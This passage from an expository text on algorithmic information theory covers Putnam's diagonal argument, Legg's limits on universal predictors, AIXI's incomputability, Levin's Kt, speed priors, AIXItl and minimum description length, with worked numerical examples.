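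These two conditions conflict. In the short modern version of the proof that Sterkenburg gives, we take any computable predictor $p$, a program that reads the bits so far and returns a probability that the next bit is 1. We then build a sequence against it:

1. Run $p$ on the bits so far.
2. If $p$ gives 1 a probability above 1/2, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
3. Go back to step 1 with the longer string.

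These instructions are a program with $p$ as a subroutine, so the sequence is computable. But $p$ never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the sequence.

For example, let $p$ count frequencies by Laplace's rule: after $n$ bits, of which $s$ were ones, the probability of another 1 is $(s+1)/(n+2)$.

| Step | Bits so far | Probability of 1 | Next bit | Probability given to that bit |
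| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The sequence alternates forever. The pattern is easy to spot, but the frequency counter tracks only the proportion of ones, which is about half. It gives the five bits a joint probability of 1/60, so storing them using its predictions takes 5.9 bits, more than the 5 bits needed without a predictor.

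We can fix this predictor by keeping separate counts for the bits that follow a 0 and the bits that follow a 1. The new version quickly learns the alternating sequence, but the same construction applied to it produces 110110011001…, which repeats 1100 forever after its first three bits. A predictor with separate counts for each pair of preceding bits would learn that pattern too, but would fail on another sequence. No such fix makes the predictor universal, because the argument applies to any computable predictor, including one that combines all the earlier fixes.

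Randomising does not help either, although it lets agents escape Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proofs. Legg (2006) points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that the program that builds the sequence can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess 0 or 1 next, then write the less likely bit. The predictor then does no better than tossing a coin, apart from a small error in the estimates.

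Suppose a learner ranks hypotheses by some proxy and predicts with the best one that fits. If a computer can carry out the whole procedure, the learner is a computable predictor, so there is a computable sequence that it never learns. The universal prior does learn that sequence, with a finite total error. A better proxy changes which sequences the learner fails on, but some will always remain. The argument does not show how often such sequences come up, so a computable proxy might still do very well in practice.

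### Putnam's own way out

Putnam thought that one kind of method escaped his argument. It keeps a list of proposed hypotheses and predicts with the first one that fits the data. If the true hypothesis is ever proposed, the method eventually settles on it. This is very close to choosing a hypothesis by a proxy, in this case its place on the list.

Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, accepts the impossibility result but rejects this exception, because any list of computable sequences that a program can generate must leave some out. Suppose a program could list all of them and nothing else. Another program could then take the first bit of the first sequence, the second bit of the second, and so on down the diagonal, and flip each one. The result would be a computable sequence that differs from every sequence on the list.

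If something other than a program, such as human creativity, generates the list, the method as a whole may not be computable. Sterkenburg, following Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, argues that in that case there is no reason to deny Carnap's methods the same outside help. A Bayesian can also wait for people to propose hypotheses and then assign weights to them.

The universal prior avoids the problem by including every program, even those that get stuck and never print another bit. But no general method can distinguish a stuck program from a slow one, so nobody can compute the prior's predictions exactly.

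### A powerful predictor must be complex

These failures matter more because each predictor fails on a sequence hardly more complex than itself. The program that builds the sequence consists of the predictor plus a few instructions for flipping its guesses. If the predictor's shortest program has 10,000 bits and the flipping takes another 100, the sequence has a complexity of at most 10,100 bits.

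Legg turned this into a theorem. His predictors guess 0 or 1 instead of giving probabilities, and a predictor *learns* a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point. Let $K(\omega)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints the infinite sequence $\omega$, and $K(p)$ the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as $p$. Then

$$p \text{ learns every } \omega \text{ with } K(\omega)\le n \quad\Longrightarrow\quad K(p) > n - c,$$

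where the constant $c$ depends on neither $p$ nor $n$. Unlimited time, memory and data do not change this.

A simple predictor can still learn some complex sequences. A sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros has a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 learns it after roughly half a million mistakes. A predictor must be complex only if it has to learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity.

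Legg also showed that a predictor of about the minimum complexity exists. It has a built-in number $h$, which is how many of the programs with at most $n$ bits print forever. To predict bit $k+1$, it runs all programs of at most $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have printed $k+1$ bits. It then takes the first of these, in a fixed order, whose first $k$ bits match the data, and predicts that program's next bit. Having $h$ lets the predictor stop without waiting for programs that may be stuck. For $n = 1{,}000$, storing $h$ takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed size.

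Building this predictor requires knowing $h$. No program can calculate $h$ from $n$, because the predictor could then use that program instead of storing $h$, which would make it far shorter than the theorem allows. So we know that this predictor exists, but we have no general way to write it down.

### Where proof runs out

Legg's other theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about such predictors. If a consistent formal system can express the statement "$p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$", then beyond some value of $n$ the system cannot prove this statement for any predictor $p$ for which it is true.

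The reasoning resembles the proof that $K$ is not computable. A program could search through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some predictor learns every sequence up to complexity $n$, and then print that predictor. This program needs a fixed number of bits for the rules of proof, plus the few bits needed to write down $n$. But the predictor it prints must have a complexity of about $n$, and a short program cannot print something whose shortest program is much longer. The search therefore can never succeed for large $n$.

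Legg estimates the threshold to be on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of machine and proof system. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. That seems too broad if it means that theory has little left to offer. The theorem rules out proofs that a predictor learns every sequence below a high complexity limit, but not proofs about other classes of sequences, even if some of those sequences are very complex.

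### How far AIXI is from computable

AIXI contains a universal predictor, so it cannot be computable either. Leike and Hutter prove this for every choice of universal machine. If AIXI were computable, an environment could run a copy of its program, as in Lattimore and Hutter's proof, but give reward 0 until the agent first deviates from that program and reward 1 from then on. AIXI learns to predict its own rewards, so the value it expects from following its program falls towards 0. But this environment has some positive weight in AIXI's prior, say one in a million, so the expected value of deviating is always at least a millionth. Once AIXI expects less than that from following its program, it should deviate from its own program, which is a contradiction.

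Mathematicians rank incomputable functions by how far they are from being computable, on a scale called the *arithmetical hierarchy*. Computable functions are at level 1 and limit-computable ones at level 2. Level 3 contains functions that could be limit-computed with a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program halts. Level 4 requires a stronger oracle. Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at level 2 or below, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything higher.

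Their main results are upper limits on each agent's position. "Within a margin" means that, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, the agent's value after every history is less than $\varepsilon$ below the best possible value.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within a margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent that knows the true, computable environment | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with an unlimited lifetime, original definition | 4 | 3 |
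| AIXI with an unlimited lifetime, revised definition | 3 | 2 |

The columns differ because of ties. Suppose going left and going right are both worth exactly 0.5. A program that approximates these values may estimate left at 0.5001 and right at 0.5000, then left at 0.50001 and right at 0.50002, and keep alternating forever, so its choice never settles. If a small loss is acceptable, the program can keep its current choice until the alternative looks better by a clear margin. As the estimates converge, it eventually stops switching.

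The original definition also counts rewards only in futures that continue for ever. This is a problem because the universal mixture includes environments that may stop producing output, and determining whether one will continue for ever is even harder than determining whether a program halts. The definition also has the odd effect that the original AIXI prefers a reward of 0.01 followed by zeros for ever to a reward of 1 after which the environment ends. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward received, so their agent takes the 1. This change also brings the approximate version down to level 2.

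Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not limit-computable only for the original definition with an unlimited lifetime and for particular universal machines, though they summarise the result without these conditions. In that setting, even a version of AIXI within a margin of optimal is not limit-computable. For an arbitrary universal machine, they prove only that AIXI is not computable. Under the revised definition, a version within any fixed margin of optimal is limit-computable for every universal machine, and the margin can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate.

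### What the approximation offers

A limit-computable agent is an *anytime algorithm*, a program that one can stop at any moment to get a provisional answer. Given a history of actions, observations and rewards, it proposes an action, may revise it as it keeps computing, and eventually settles on one. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a limit-computable exploring agent with the weak form of asymptotic optimality. The agent is based on BayesExp, which adds to AIXI a drive to gather knowledge.

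But nobody can tell when the program has settled, and no computable limit on the waiting time works in every case. A real agent has to act at some point, and a real predictor has to predict before the next bit arrives. Sterkenburg sees a dilemma. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule decides, the method can't be used in practice.

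Redefining "possible method" to include every limit-computable predictor does not help either. The universal prior would then count as a possible method, because its predictions are limit-computable. But the class would also include all other limit-computable predictors, and the diagonal argument applies there too. For any limit-computable predictor, there is a limit-computable sequence that it never learns. Sterkenburg shows that the same problem arises at every higher level of the hierarchy.

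Defenders of Solomonoff's theory often call it a "gold standard" that practical systems should approximate, for example by limiting the number of steps for which each program may run. Allowing more steps does bring such a system closer to the ideal, but Sterkenburg points out that *any* computable predictor counts as an approximation of this kind, given a suitable universal machine and suitable limits. Defenders also often answer the charge of incomputability by pointing to approximations, and the charge of arbitrariness by pointing out that different universal priors come to agree as data accumulate. Sterkenburg cites a 2023 argument by Sven Neth that they cannot give both answers together, because two computable approximations need not come to agree.

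The ideal can still inspire good algorithms, but the guarantee in Solomonoff's theorem does not extend to them, so each approximation needs its own proof. The margin in Leike and Hutter's result is also relative to the agent's own prior. With a dogmatic prior, a nearly optimal AIXI may behave as badly as an exactly optimal one.

### Three ways round the limit

A computable substitute cannot succeed on every computable sequence, so it needs a weaker goal. One option is to limit the running time of the environments. Legg describes a short, fixed predictor that, after seeing $n$ bits, runs every program of at most $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and predicts the next bit using the first program, in a fixed order, that matches the data. It learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, prints the first $n$ bits in fewer than $2^n$ steps, however complex the sequence is. This does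 not contradict his first theorem, because the sequence that defeats this predictor takes longer than this limit to compute. The same method works with a limit of $2^{2^n}$ steps, or any other computable limit.

So the sequences that only a complex predictor can learn are all extraordinarily slow to compute. This makes the theorem less of a concern in practice, since few real data sources are likely to produce such sequences. But the short predictor is still too slow to be useful in practice. For one prediction, it needs up to about 4 million steps after 10 bits of data and $5\times10^{30}$ after 50 bits. Legg therefore suggests also limiting the predictor's resources and asking how quickly it learns. One way to take time into account is to use a speed prior, which penalises a hypothesis for its running time as well as its length.

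Another option is to limit the class of models. If a program can list the models and calculate their probabilities, it can also calculate a weighted mixture of them to any precision, and dominance gives the mixture a guarantee for every model in the class. The frequency counter from the worked example is such a mixture, since averaging over all possible biases of a coin gives Laplace's rule. It learns the bias of any coin, but it fails on 101010… because no bias makes a coin alternate.

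Carnap took this route in his reply to Putnam. Putnam had argued that existing scientific methods could establish even a law about which colour appears at the prime-numbered positions, so an adequate theory must allow for such a law. Carnap replied that no physicist would take it seriously. He wanted to consider only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Both have a point, but a computable method can meet only Carnap's demand. Context-tree weighting, a prediction method that mixes over models with a short memory, works with a class much like his.

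Finally, one can change what counts as success. Instead of asking a predictor to find the truth, one can ask it to do almost as well as the best of a given pool of predictors. Let $L(x)$ be the number of bits it takes to store the data $x$ with a predictor's help. For a mixture that gives predictor $i$ the weight $w_i$,

$$L_{\text{mixture}}(x) - L_i(x) \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}$$

on every sequence, with no assumption about where the data come from. With 1,024 equally weighted predictors, the mixture never falls more than 10 bits behind the best of them. Putnam's construction still works against it: after a million bits of the sequence built to defeat the mixture, its total is at least a million. But every predictor in the pool then has a total of at least 999,990, so none of them has learned the sequence either.

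One can also judge a method by its average over many tasks. A rule that fails completely on one sequence may still have the best average, so Putnam's argument does not refute claims about averages. Bennett's claim for weakness is one of these, since it concerns how likely a hypothesis is to generalise across a finite set of tasks. How much such an average means depends on the tasks and their weights. The no-free-lunch theorems show that weighting all tasks equally can give every method the same average.

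## Adding running time to program length

Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable because there is no general way to tell when to stop waiting for a slow program. Ranking programs by running time as well as length solves this problem. Each extra step lowers a program's rank, so a program that has run for long enough must rank below one that has already finished, and we can stop running it.

### Levin's Kt

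In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

$$Kt(x) := \min_p \{\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p) : U(p)=x\},$$

where $t(p)$ is the number of steps that the universal machine $U$ takes to print $x$ from the program $p$. Doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit of program.

Suppose that a 100-bit program prints some string after $2^{80}$ steps, and a 130-bit program prints the same string after $2^{20}$ steps. The first program is 30 bits shorter. Under Kt, where a lower score is better, the first scores $100+80=180$ and the second scores $130+20=150$, so the second is better by 30 bits. On a computer that executes a billion steps per second, the first program would take about 38 million years and the second about a millisecond.

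To compute $Kt(x)$, we start with a program that contains $x$ and prints it. This program halts quickly, so we know its score, say 20. A program of $\ell$ bits can score below 20 only if it finishes in fewer than $2^{20-\ell}$ steps. A 5-bit program therefore has fewer than 32,768 steps, and programs of 20 bits or more are ruled out. There are at most $2^\ell$ programs of length $\ell$, so testing all the programs of one length takes at most $2^{20}$ steps, and testing all 19 lengths takes about 20 million. By then, every program that can score below 20 has printed $x$, so the lowest score found is $Kt(x)$.

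The search is finite but rarely practical. For a string of 100 random bits, the same method takes more than $10^{30}$ steps. More generally, an algorithm can list all strings whose Kt is $n$ in time that grows exponentially with $n$ (Levin, 2026, *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first published in 1984).

Like $K$, Kt depends on the choice of universal machine, but for Kt this choice affects running times as well as program lengths. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) notes that simulating a machine for $t$ steps may slow it down by a factor proportional to $\log t$. Because Kt takes the logarithm of the time, this slowdown adds only about six bits, plus a constant, for a run of $2^{80}$ steps.

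The rate of one bit per doubling of running time is a choice. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) treats $K$ and Kt as two cases in a continuum of measures, which differ in how they weigh length against the logarithm of time. All measures that give time a positive weight penalise slow programs, but they can rank the same two programs differently.

### Searching in order of Kt

Levin also used this idea to solve problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, such as factorising a large number. As *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes it, the method sets a total time limit $T$ and gives each program $q$ a share of it in proportion to a prior probability $P(q)$, for example $2^{-\ell(q)}$. It then runs the programs and checks their outputs. If none solves the problem, it doubles $T$ and starts again.

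If a program $p$ solves the problem in $f$ steps, this search finds a solution in at most about $f/P(p)$ steps, apart from a constant factor. The factor $1/P(p)$ does not grow with problem size, so the search is asymptotically as fast as the best program. But for a 30-bit program that takes one second, this factor alone raises the bound to 34 years. Schmidhuber remarks that such optimality results may be academic exercises because they ignore enormous constants.

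His own system, OOPS, is meant to reduce the constant by storing the programs that solved earlier problems and reusing their parts. It first learned to print any number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. Within a few more days it found a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle and solved every case up to 30 discs, the largest of which needs more than a billion moves. So time-limited search over programs can work on real tasks, at least with a well-chosen programming language and helpful training problems.

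Levin's guarantee applies to solutions that can be checked as soon as they are found. A forecast of tomorrow's data cannot be checked today, so the guarantee does not show that hypotheses with low Kt predict well. Showing that requires a prior and a bound on its prediction errors.

### Two speed priors

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, introduced a prior based on the fastest way of computing data. His postulate is that all the data that no method can compute within time $t$ should together have a prior probability of at most about $1/t$. He had already described a way of drawing data from such a prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, a paper of 2000:

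1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If this takes $i$ tosses, allow the machine $2^i$ steps.
2. Run the universal machine. Whenever it asks for another bit of its program, toss the coin to choose the bit, and halve the number of steps allowed.
3. Stop when the machine has used up its allowance.

The speed prior of $x$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$. A particular program of $\ell$ bits can run for $t$ steps only if the coin produces those $\ell$ bits, which has probability $2^{-\ell}$. Choosing the bits also halves the allowance $\ell$ times, so the original allowance must be at least about $2^\ell t$ steps, which has probability about $2^{-\ell}/t$. The program's length therefore reduces its probability by a factor of $2^{-\ell}$ twice, once through the choice of bits and once through the allowance.

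Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a variant that follows Kt directly and charges for length only once. Up to a constant factor in the first case, the two priors are

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} \frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}, \qquad S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

Here $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is Schmidhuber's prior, and $t(p,x)$ is the time $p$ takes to print $x$. In the earlier example, the 130-bit program has a weight of $2^{-150}$ under $S_{Kt}$, and the 100-bit program has a weight of $2^{-180}$. Under Schmidhuber's prior, both have a weight of about $2^{-280}$.

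Both priors also shift towards faster programs as data accumulate, even among programs that fit all the data so far. Suppose that program A has 10 bits and takes $n^2$ steps to print the first $n$ bits, while program B has 20 bits and takes $n$ steps. The universal prior favours A by 1,024 to 1 as long as both fit the data. Under $S_{Kt}$ the ratio is $1{,}024/n$, so A is favoured by about 10 to 1 after 100 bits, the two have equal weight after 1,024 bits, and B is favoured by nearly 1,000 to 1 after a million bits. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the two reach equal weight only after about a million bits.

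### Which sequences they learn

For sequences without randomness, both priors come with a good guarantee. Filan and colleagues prove that if some program prints the sequence in polynomial time, meaning that the first $n$ bits take at most some fixed power of $n$ steps, then the number of wrong guesses among the first $n$ grows at most in proportion to $\log n$. The proof again uses dominance. If the program has $\ell$ bits, $S_{Kt}$ gives the first $n$ bits of the sequence a probability of at least $2^{-\ell}/t$, and the number of errors is at most

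$$2\ln\frac{1}{S_{Kt}(x_{1:n})} \;\le\; 2\,(\ell \ln 2 + \ln t).$$

For a 100-bit program that takes $n^2$ steps, this bound allows at most 193 errors in the first million guesses and 221 in the first billion. Solomonoff's universal prior has a fixed limit of about 139 errors in this example, so making the predictor computable replaces a fixed limit with one that rises slowly forever. Schmidhuber's prior replaces $\ell$ with $2\ell$ in the bound, which allows 332 errors in the first million guesses.

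The two priors differ for random data. Filan and colleagues consider distributions $\mu$ that are *estimable in polynomial time*, meaning that a polynomial-time program can calculate the probability of any string to within a constant factor. Let $L_\mu$ be the expected total loss over $n$ predictions of a predictor that knows $\mu$, with each loss between 0 and 1. They prove that a predictor using $S_{Kt}$ has an expected total loss of at most

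$$L_\mu + 2D_n + 2\sqrt{L_\mu D_n}, \qquad D_n = O(\log n).$$

The excess loss is therefore at most of order $\sqrt{n\log n}$, and the excess per prediction shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. For example, if the informed predictor is wrong 300,000 times in a million predictions and $D_n$ is 100, the excess is at most about 11,200 errors. The constant hidden in $D_n$ depends on $\mu$, so the theorem's bound varies with the source.

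The same method gives a useless bound for Schmidhuber's prior. Because this prior counts length twice, $D_n$ gains an extra term, the entropy of the first $n$ bits, which grows in proportion to $n$ for sequences such as coin tosses. The bound then allows an error at every step. This shows only that the proof fails. Filan and colleagues leave open whether a comparable result holds for this prior, though they suspect that none does.

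A rough calculation suggests that they are right. Suppose a coin shows 1 with probability 0.7. A typical sequence $x$ of its tosses has no program much shorter than $-\log_2\mu(x)$ bits, so Schmidhuber's prior gives it a probability of roughly $\mu(x)^2$, the square of the true value. If the same squaring carried over to single tosses, the odds for the next one would be 0.49 to 0.09, giving a probability of 0.84 for another 1. A predictor that only names the more likely bit would lose nothing. But a gambler who used this prior would risk 3 units to win 1 by betting that the next toss is a 1, expecting to gain 0.38 units per toss but losing 0.2 on average. The estimate for whole sequences does not determine the odds at each toss, so this calculation is not a proof.

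### What they cost to compute

Greater accuracy might justify a longer computation, but $S_{Kt}$ takes extremely long to compute. Filan and colleagues calculated how long it takes to approximate each prior to within any fixed percentage. Their results and the error bounds follow.

| | Schmidhuber's prior | $S_{Kt}$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors on sequences computable in polynomial time | at most of order $\log n$ | at most of order $\log n$ |
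| Excess loss on random data estimable in polynomial time | open in 2016 | at most of order $\sqrt{n\log n}$ |
| Time to compute for any string of $n$ bits | at most exponential | at most doubly exponential |
| Time along a sequence computable in polynomial time | polynomial | at most exponential |

The method runs programs in phases. In phase $i$, every program of $\ell \le i$ bits gets $2^{i-\ell}$ steps, and the computation stops when the remaining programs can no longer change the total by much. For Schmidhuber's prior, the remaining programs add at most $2^{-k}$ to the total after $k$ phases. A string of 10 bits therefore needs about 20 phases, or about 40 million steps, ignoring polynomial factors and the exact precision. For $S_{Kt}$, long programs that finish quickly may still add about $1/k$ after $k$ phases, so the same string needs about 1,000 phases, or more than $10^{300}$ steps.

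No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either prior for all strings. If one could, Putnam's diagonal construction would turn the approximation into a polynomial-time sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, which would contradict the error bound.

A predictor can run faster if the user fixes the time limit in advance. Filan and colleagues describe a 1989 method by Vladimir Vovk that runs in polynomial time and predicts all sources below a chosen level of complexity and running time. But if the user chooses a limit of $n^3$ steps and the source needs $n^4$, the method is no longer guaranteed to predict it. $S_{Kt}$ needs no preset limit, so it is more general but much slower.

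### AIXItl, an agent with limits on length and time

One way to get a computable agent is to replace the universal prior in AIXI's formula with a speed prior. Schmidhuber calls this agent AIS and says that its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever the speed prior dominates the true distribution. As with AIXI, this convergence does not ensure that the agent explores enough.

Hutter first considered a mixture of all environment models of at most $l$ bits that run within time $t$, but rejected it because the agent would still have to plan by checking every possible future. In chess, such an agent would beat only other brute-force players, which play very badly when given a reasonable amount of time. His agent *AIXItl* therefore searches through complete agents, which may plan by any method.

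Each candidate is a program that reads the history and outputs an action and an estimate of the total reward it will earn from then on. A program could win every comparison by exaggerating this estimate, so Hutter requires a proof that, after every possible history, the estimate is at most the program's true expected reward under AIXI's universal prior. That expected reward is incomputable, but one can prove lower bounds on it, for example by adding up the rewards from the environment programs examined so far.

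AIXItl then works as follows:

1. Go through all strings of a fixed length $l_P$, and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its reward.
2. Discard any of these programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history. If a program has not answered after $t$ steps, set its estimate to 0.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.
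5. Receive the next observation and reward, and return to step 3.

Hutter calls this a "best vote" because a single program wins each cycle, regardless of how many others agree with it. Suppose program A proposes going left with an estimate of 0.4, B proposes going right with 0.7, and C proposes waiting with 0.2. AIXItl goes right, even if waiting would earn 0.9 and C had no time to justify a higher estimate.

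The agent runs at most about $2^l$ programs for $t$ steps each, so each cycle takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps. With $l=100$ and $t$ equal to a million, that is about $10^{36}$ steps. Before the agent first acts, it also needs $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps to find the proofs. The proofs are usually much longer than the programs, and if they have 1,000 bits, finding them takes about $10^{307}$ steps.

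Hutter's theorem compares AIXItl with every program that has at most $l$ bits, takes at most $t$ steps per cycle, and has a proof of validity of at most $l_P$ bits. AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as theirs after every history, which Hutter calls being "effectively more or equally intelligent". He summarises this by saying that if a computable solution to the problem of AI exists, AIXItl is one.

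That summary goes further than the theorem. AIXItl maximises the reward that programs can *prove* they will get, whereas AIXI maximises expected reward. A short, fast program that acts very well has no influence on AIXItl if it cannot justify its actions with high estimates, or if the proof of its validity is too long. Hutter acknowledges both possibilities but doubts that good policies can be completely separate from some process of justification.

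AIXItl may earn less than a proven estimate, because the estimate assumes that the same program stays in control. Suppose a program proves that it can earn 0.7 by walking to a distant reward, and AIXItl takes the first step. In the next cycle, the program may report only 0, which is valid as long as rewards cannot be negative. If another program then reports 0.1 for turning back, AIXItl turns back. The theorem allows this because it compares estimates, not the rewards that AIXItl collects. Hutter raises a related concern that a program may be bad at continuing a strategy that another one started, like a chess player who takes over someone else's game.

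AIXItl may also use about $2^l$ times as much computing time as its rivals, so the theorem does not show that it is the best agent for the time it uses. The choice of universal machine still matters because the estimates refer to AIXI's universal prior. Hutter expects AIXItl to behave, "in some sense", more and more like AIXI as all three limits grow.

### Computable intelligence tests

The Legg-Hutter score is incomputable too. A test that can be run needs a finite set of environments and a computable weight. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) describes Levin's Kt as a popular replacement for $K$. The reason, according to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), is that counting running time makes a program that never finishes rank as more complex than any program known to finish.

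An environment has no final step, so Kt needs a small change before it can be used here. In their *anytime intelligence test* of 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe take the environment's longest response time over a fixed number of interactions and add its logarithm to the length of the environment's program. Suppose one environment has a 20-bit program and may take $2^{30}$ steps to respond, while another has a 35-bit program and always responds within $2^{10}$ steps. Length alone gives the first environment 32,768 times the weight of the second. With response time included, their complexities are 50 and 45, so the second gets 32 times the weight of the first.

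The test begins with simple environments and short sessions, then makes the tasks harder or easier depending on how well the agent does. It can stop at any time and give a provisional score, which should become more accurate with more testing. The environments must also respond quickly enough for a person or machine to interact with them, which the original Legg-Hutter score does not require.

In their 2011 approximation, Shane Legg and Joel Veness avoided calculating complexity by generating random programs in a small programming language, in such a way that short programs came up more often. They used each program as an environment, with a limit on its computing time, and scored the agent by its average reward over the sample. If an agent earns 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7 in three sampled environments, its estimated score is 0.5. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise.

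Bill Hibbard objected that the Legg-Hutter score gives most of its weight to easy environments. His alternative, also from 2011, arranges environments in sets of increasing difficulty and defines an agent's intelligence as the number of the hardest set it can pass. This avoids summing rewards with weights like $2^{-K(\mu)}$, but the designer still has to decide how to order and group the environments.

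These are ways of measuring agents, and a good score does not prove that an agent is optimal in general. The scores still depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Choosing a small language before the test makes that dependence visible but does not remove it.

### Is the world cheap to compute?

Speed priors work well if the data come from a process that a computer can simulate quickly. Schmidhuber supports this assumption in his Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior* by pointing out that most data on a personal computer took microseconds to compute, some took seconds, and very few took days. This seems like weak evidence about nature, because people choose to run programs that finish in a reasonable time.

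He also argues that if the whole universe is the output of a deterministic program, the machine that runs it presumably has limited resources, so universes that take more computation should be rarer. If so, the probability that the universe will last $2^n$ times as long as it has so far would be at most about $2^{-n}$. Events that look random, such as the decay of a neutron, would follow some still undiscovered rule that is fast to compute. Large-scale quantum computers would not work well, because simulating them would take too many resources.

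The last prediction makes the assumption testable, since a large and reliable quantum computer would count strongly against it. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) nevertheless uses a finite version of the speed prior in its work on quantum algorithms for prediction. The two are compatible because one can use the prior to predict ordinary data without applying it to the universe as a whole.

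For practical purposes, it is enough to make the weaker assumption that the data an agent sees take little computation to produce, whether or not this is true of the universe. Hutter thinks that this holds for many tasks, including classification and sequence prediction problems. But he also mentions the chemistry of biomolecules, which is hard to simulate, and games against a strong opponent, whose moves may take a great deal of computation to predict. In such cases, the environment carries out the long computation and the learner only observes the result.

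If the assumption is false, the guarantees can disappear. Suppose a 100-bit program generates the data but needs $2^n$ steps for the first $n$ bits. Prediction with the universal prior still makes at most about 139 errors. The bound for $S_{Kt}$ becomes $1.39\times(100+n)$, which is more than the $n$ guesses made. This does not show that $S_{Kt}$ would do badly on this source, though like any computable method it must fail on some computable sequence.

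A defender of speed priors can reply that the slow hypothesis would be useless anyway. At the hundredth bit, running it takes about $10^{30}$ steps, so an agent that gives it a low weight loses nothing it could have used. I think this is the best argument for taking time into account, but it concerns what a learner can compute, not what is likely to be true. In the first example of this section, Kt favours the 130-bit program by a factor of about a billion. If the 100-bit program is true and the two disagree about what comes next, the agent will be confidently wrong. It could instead refuse to run the slow program but still allow that a hypothesis it cannot compute might be true, which matters if its mistakes can be fatal.

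A world that takes little computation to run can still be very hard to learn. For example, a fast generator of seemingly random bits might have a 200-bit program, including a hidden key, and take $n^2$ steps to print $n$ bits. A learner using Schmidhuber's prior would make at most about 610 errors in its first million guesses, while one that tossed a coin would make about 500,000. But the time needed to compute the prior, though polynomial in $n$, includes a factor of $2^{2\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. For $\ell = 200$, this factor is about $10^{120}$. Hutter similarly argues that AIXI needs very little information to learn how to decrypt messages, because the method of finding the secret factors has a short description, but that no practical amount of preparation time would let AIXItl find those factors.

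## Measuring description length within a restricted class of models

Speed priors give some weight to every program, which is why they take so long to compute. A learner can avoid most of this computation by fixing in advance a smaller class of models whose predictions are quick to compute. The length of the shortest description within the class is then computable, and some methods of this kind run on an ordinary laptop. However, the learner is only guaranteed to do about as well as the best model in the class, which may not be good enough.

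### Bits for the model and bits for the data

The best-known method is the *minimum description length* principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. Imagine sending some data $D$ to a friend. You first name a model $H$ from a class you have both agreed on, and then encode the data using the probabilities that $H$ gives. The principle is to choose the model that makes the whole message shortest:

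$$\min_{H}\,\big[L(H) + L(D\mid H)\big], \qquad L(D\mid H) = -\log_2 P_H(D).$$

$L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to name the model, and $L(D\mid H)$ is the number needed to encode the data given the model. A more flexible class usually contains a model that fits the data better, but naming that model takes more bits. The search for the smallest total, $L(H) + L(D\mid H)$, also ends, because a model that takes more bits to name than the smallest total found so far cannot improve on it.

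For example, suppose the data are coin tosses and the class contains nine coins. One bit indicates whether the coin is fair. If it is not, three more bits specify one of eight other probabilities of heads: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. The table gives the total message length for two sets of tosses. It omits five coins that give longer messages than the other four for the longer set.

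| Probability of heads | Bits for the model | Total for 7 heads in 10 | Total for 70 heads in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11.0 | 101.0 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 13.1 | 95.2 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 12.8 | 92.1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 13.2 | 96.2 |

Both sets of tosses are 70% heads, but the principle selects the fair coin after 10 tosses and the 0.7 coin after 100. The 0.7 coin saves about 0.12 bits per toss, so it takes 26 tosses to offset the three extra bits needed to specify it.

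The result after 10 tosses also depends on the code we chose for naming the coins. If all nine names had equal length, each would take $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits. The 0.7 coin would then give the shortest description after 10 tosses, at 12.0 bits against 13.2 for the fair coin. After 100 tosses, the same coin gives the shortest description under both codes. This is a small version of the problem of choosing a universal machine. Here the constant is only about three bits, so the choice of code matters mainly when data are scarce.

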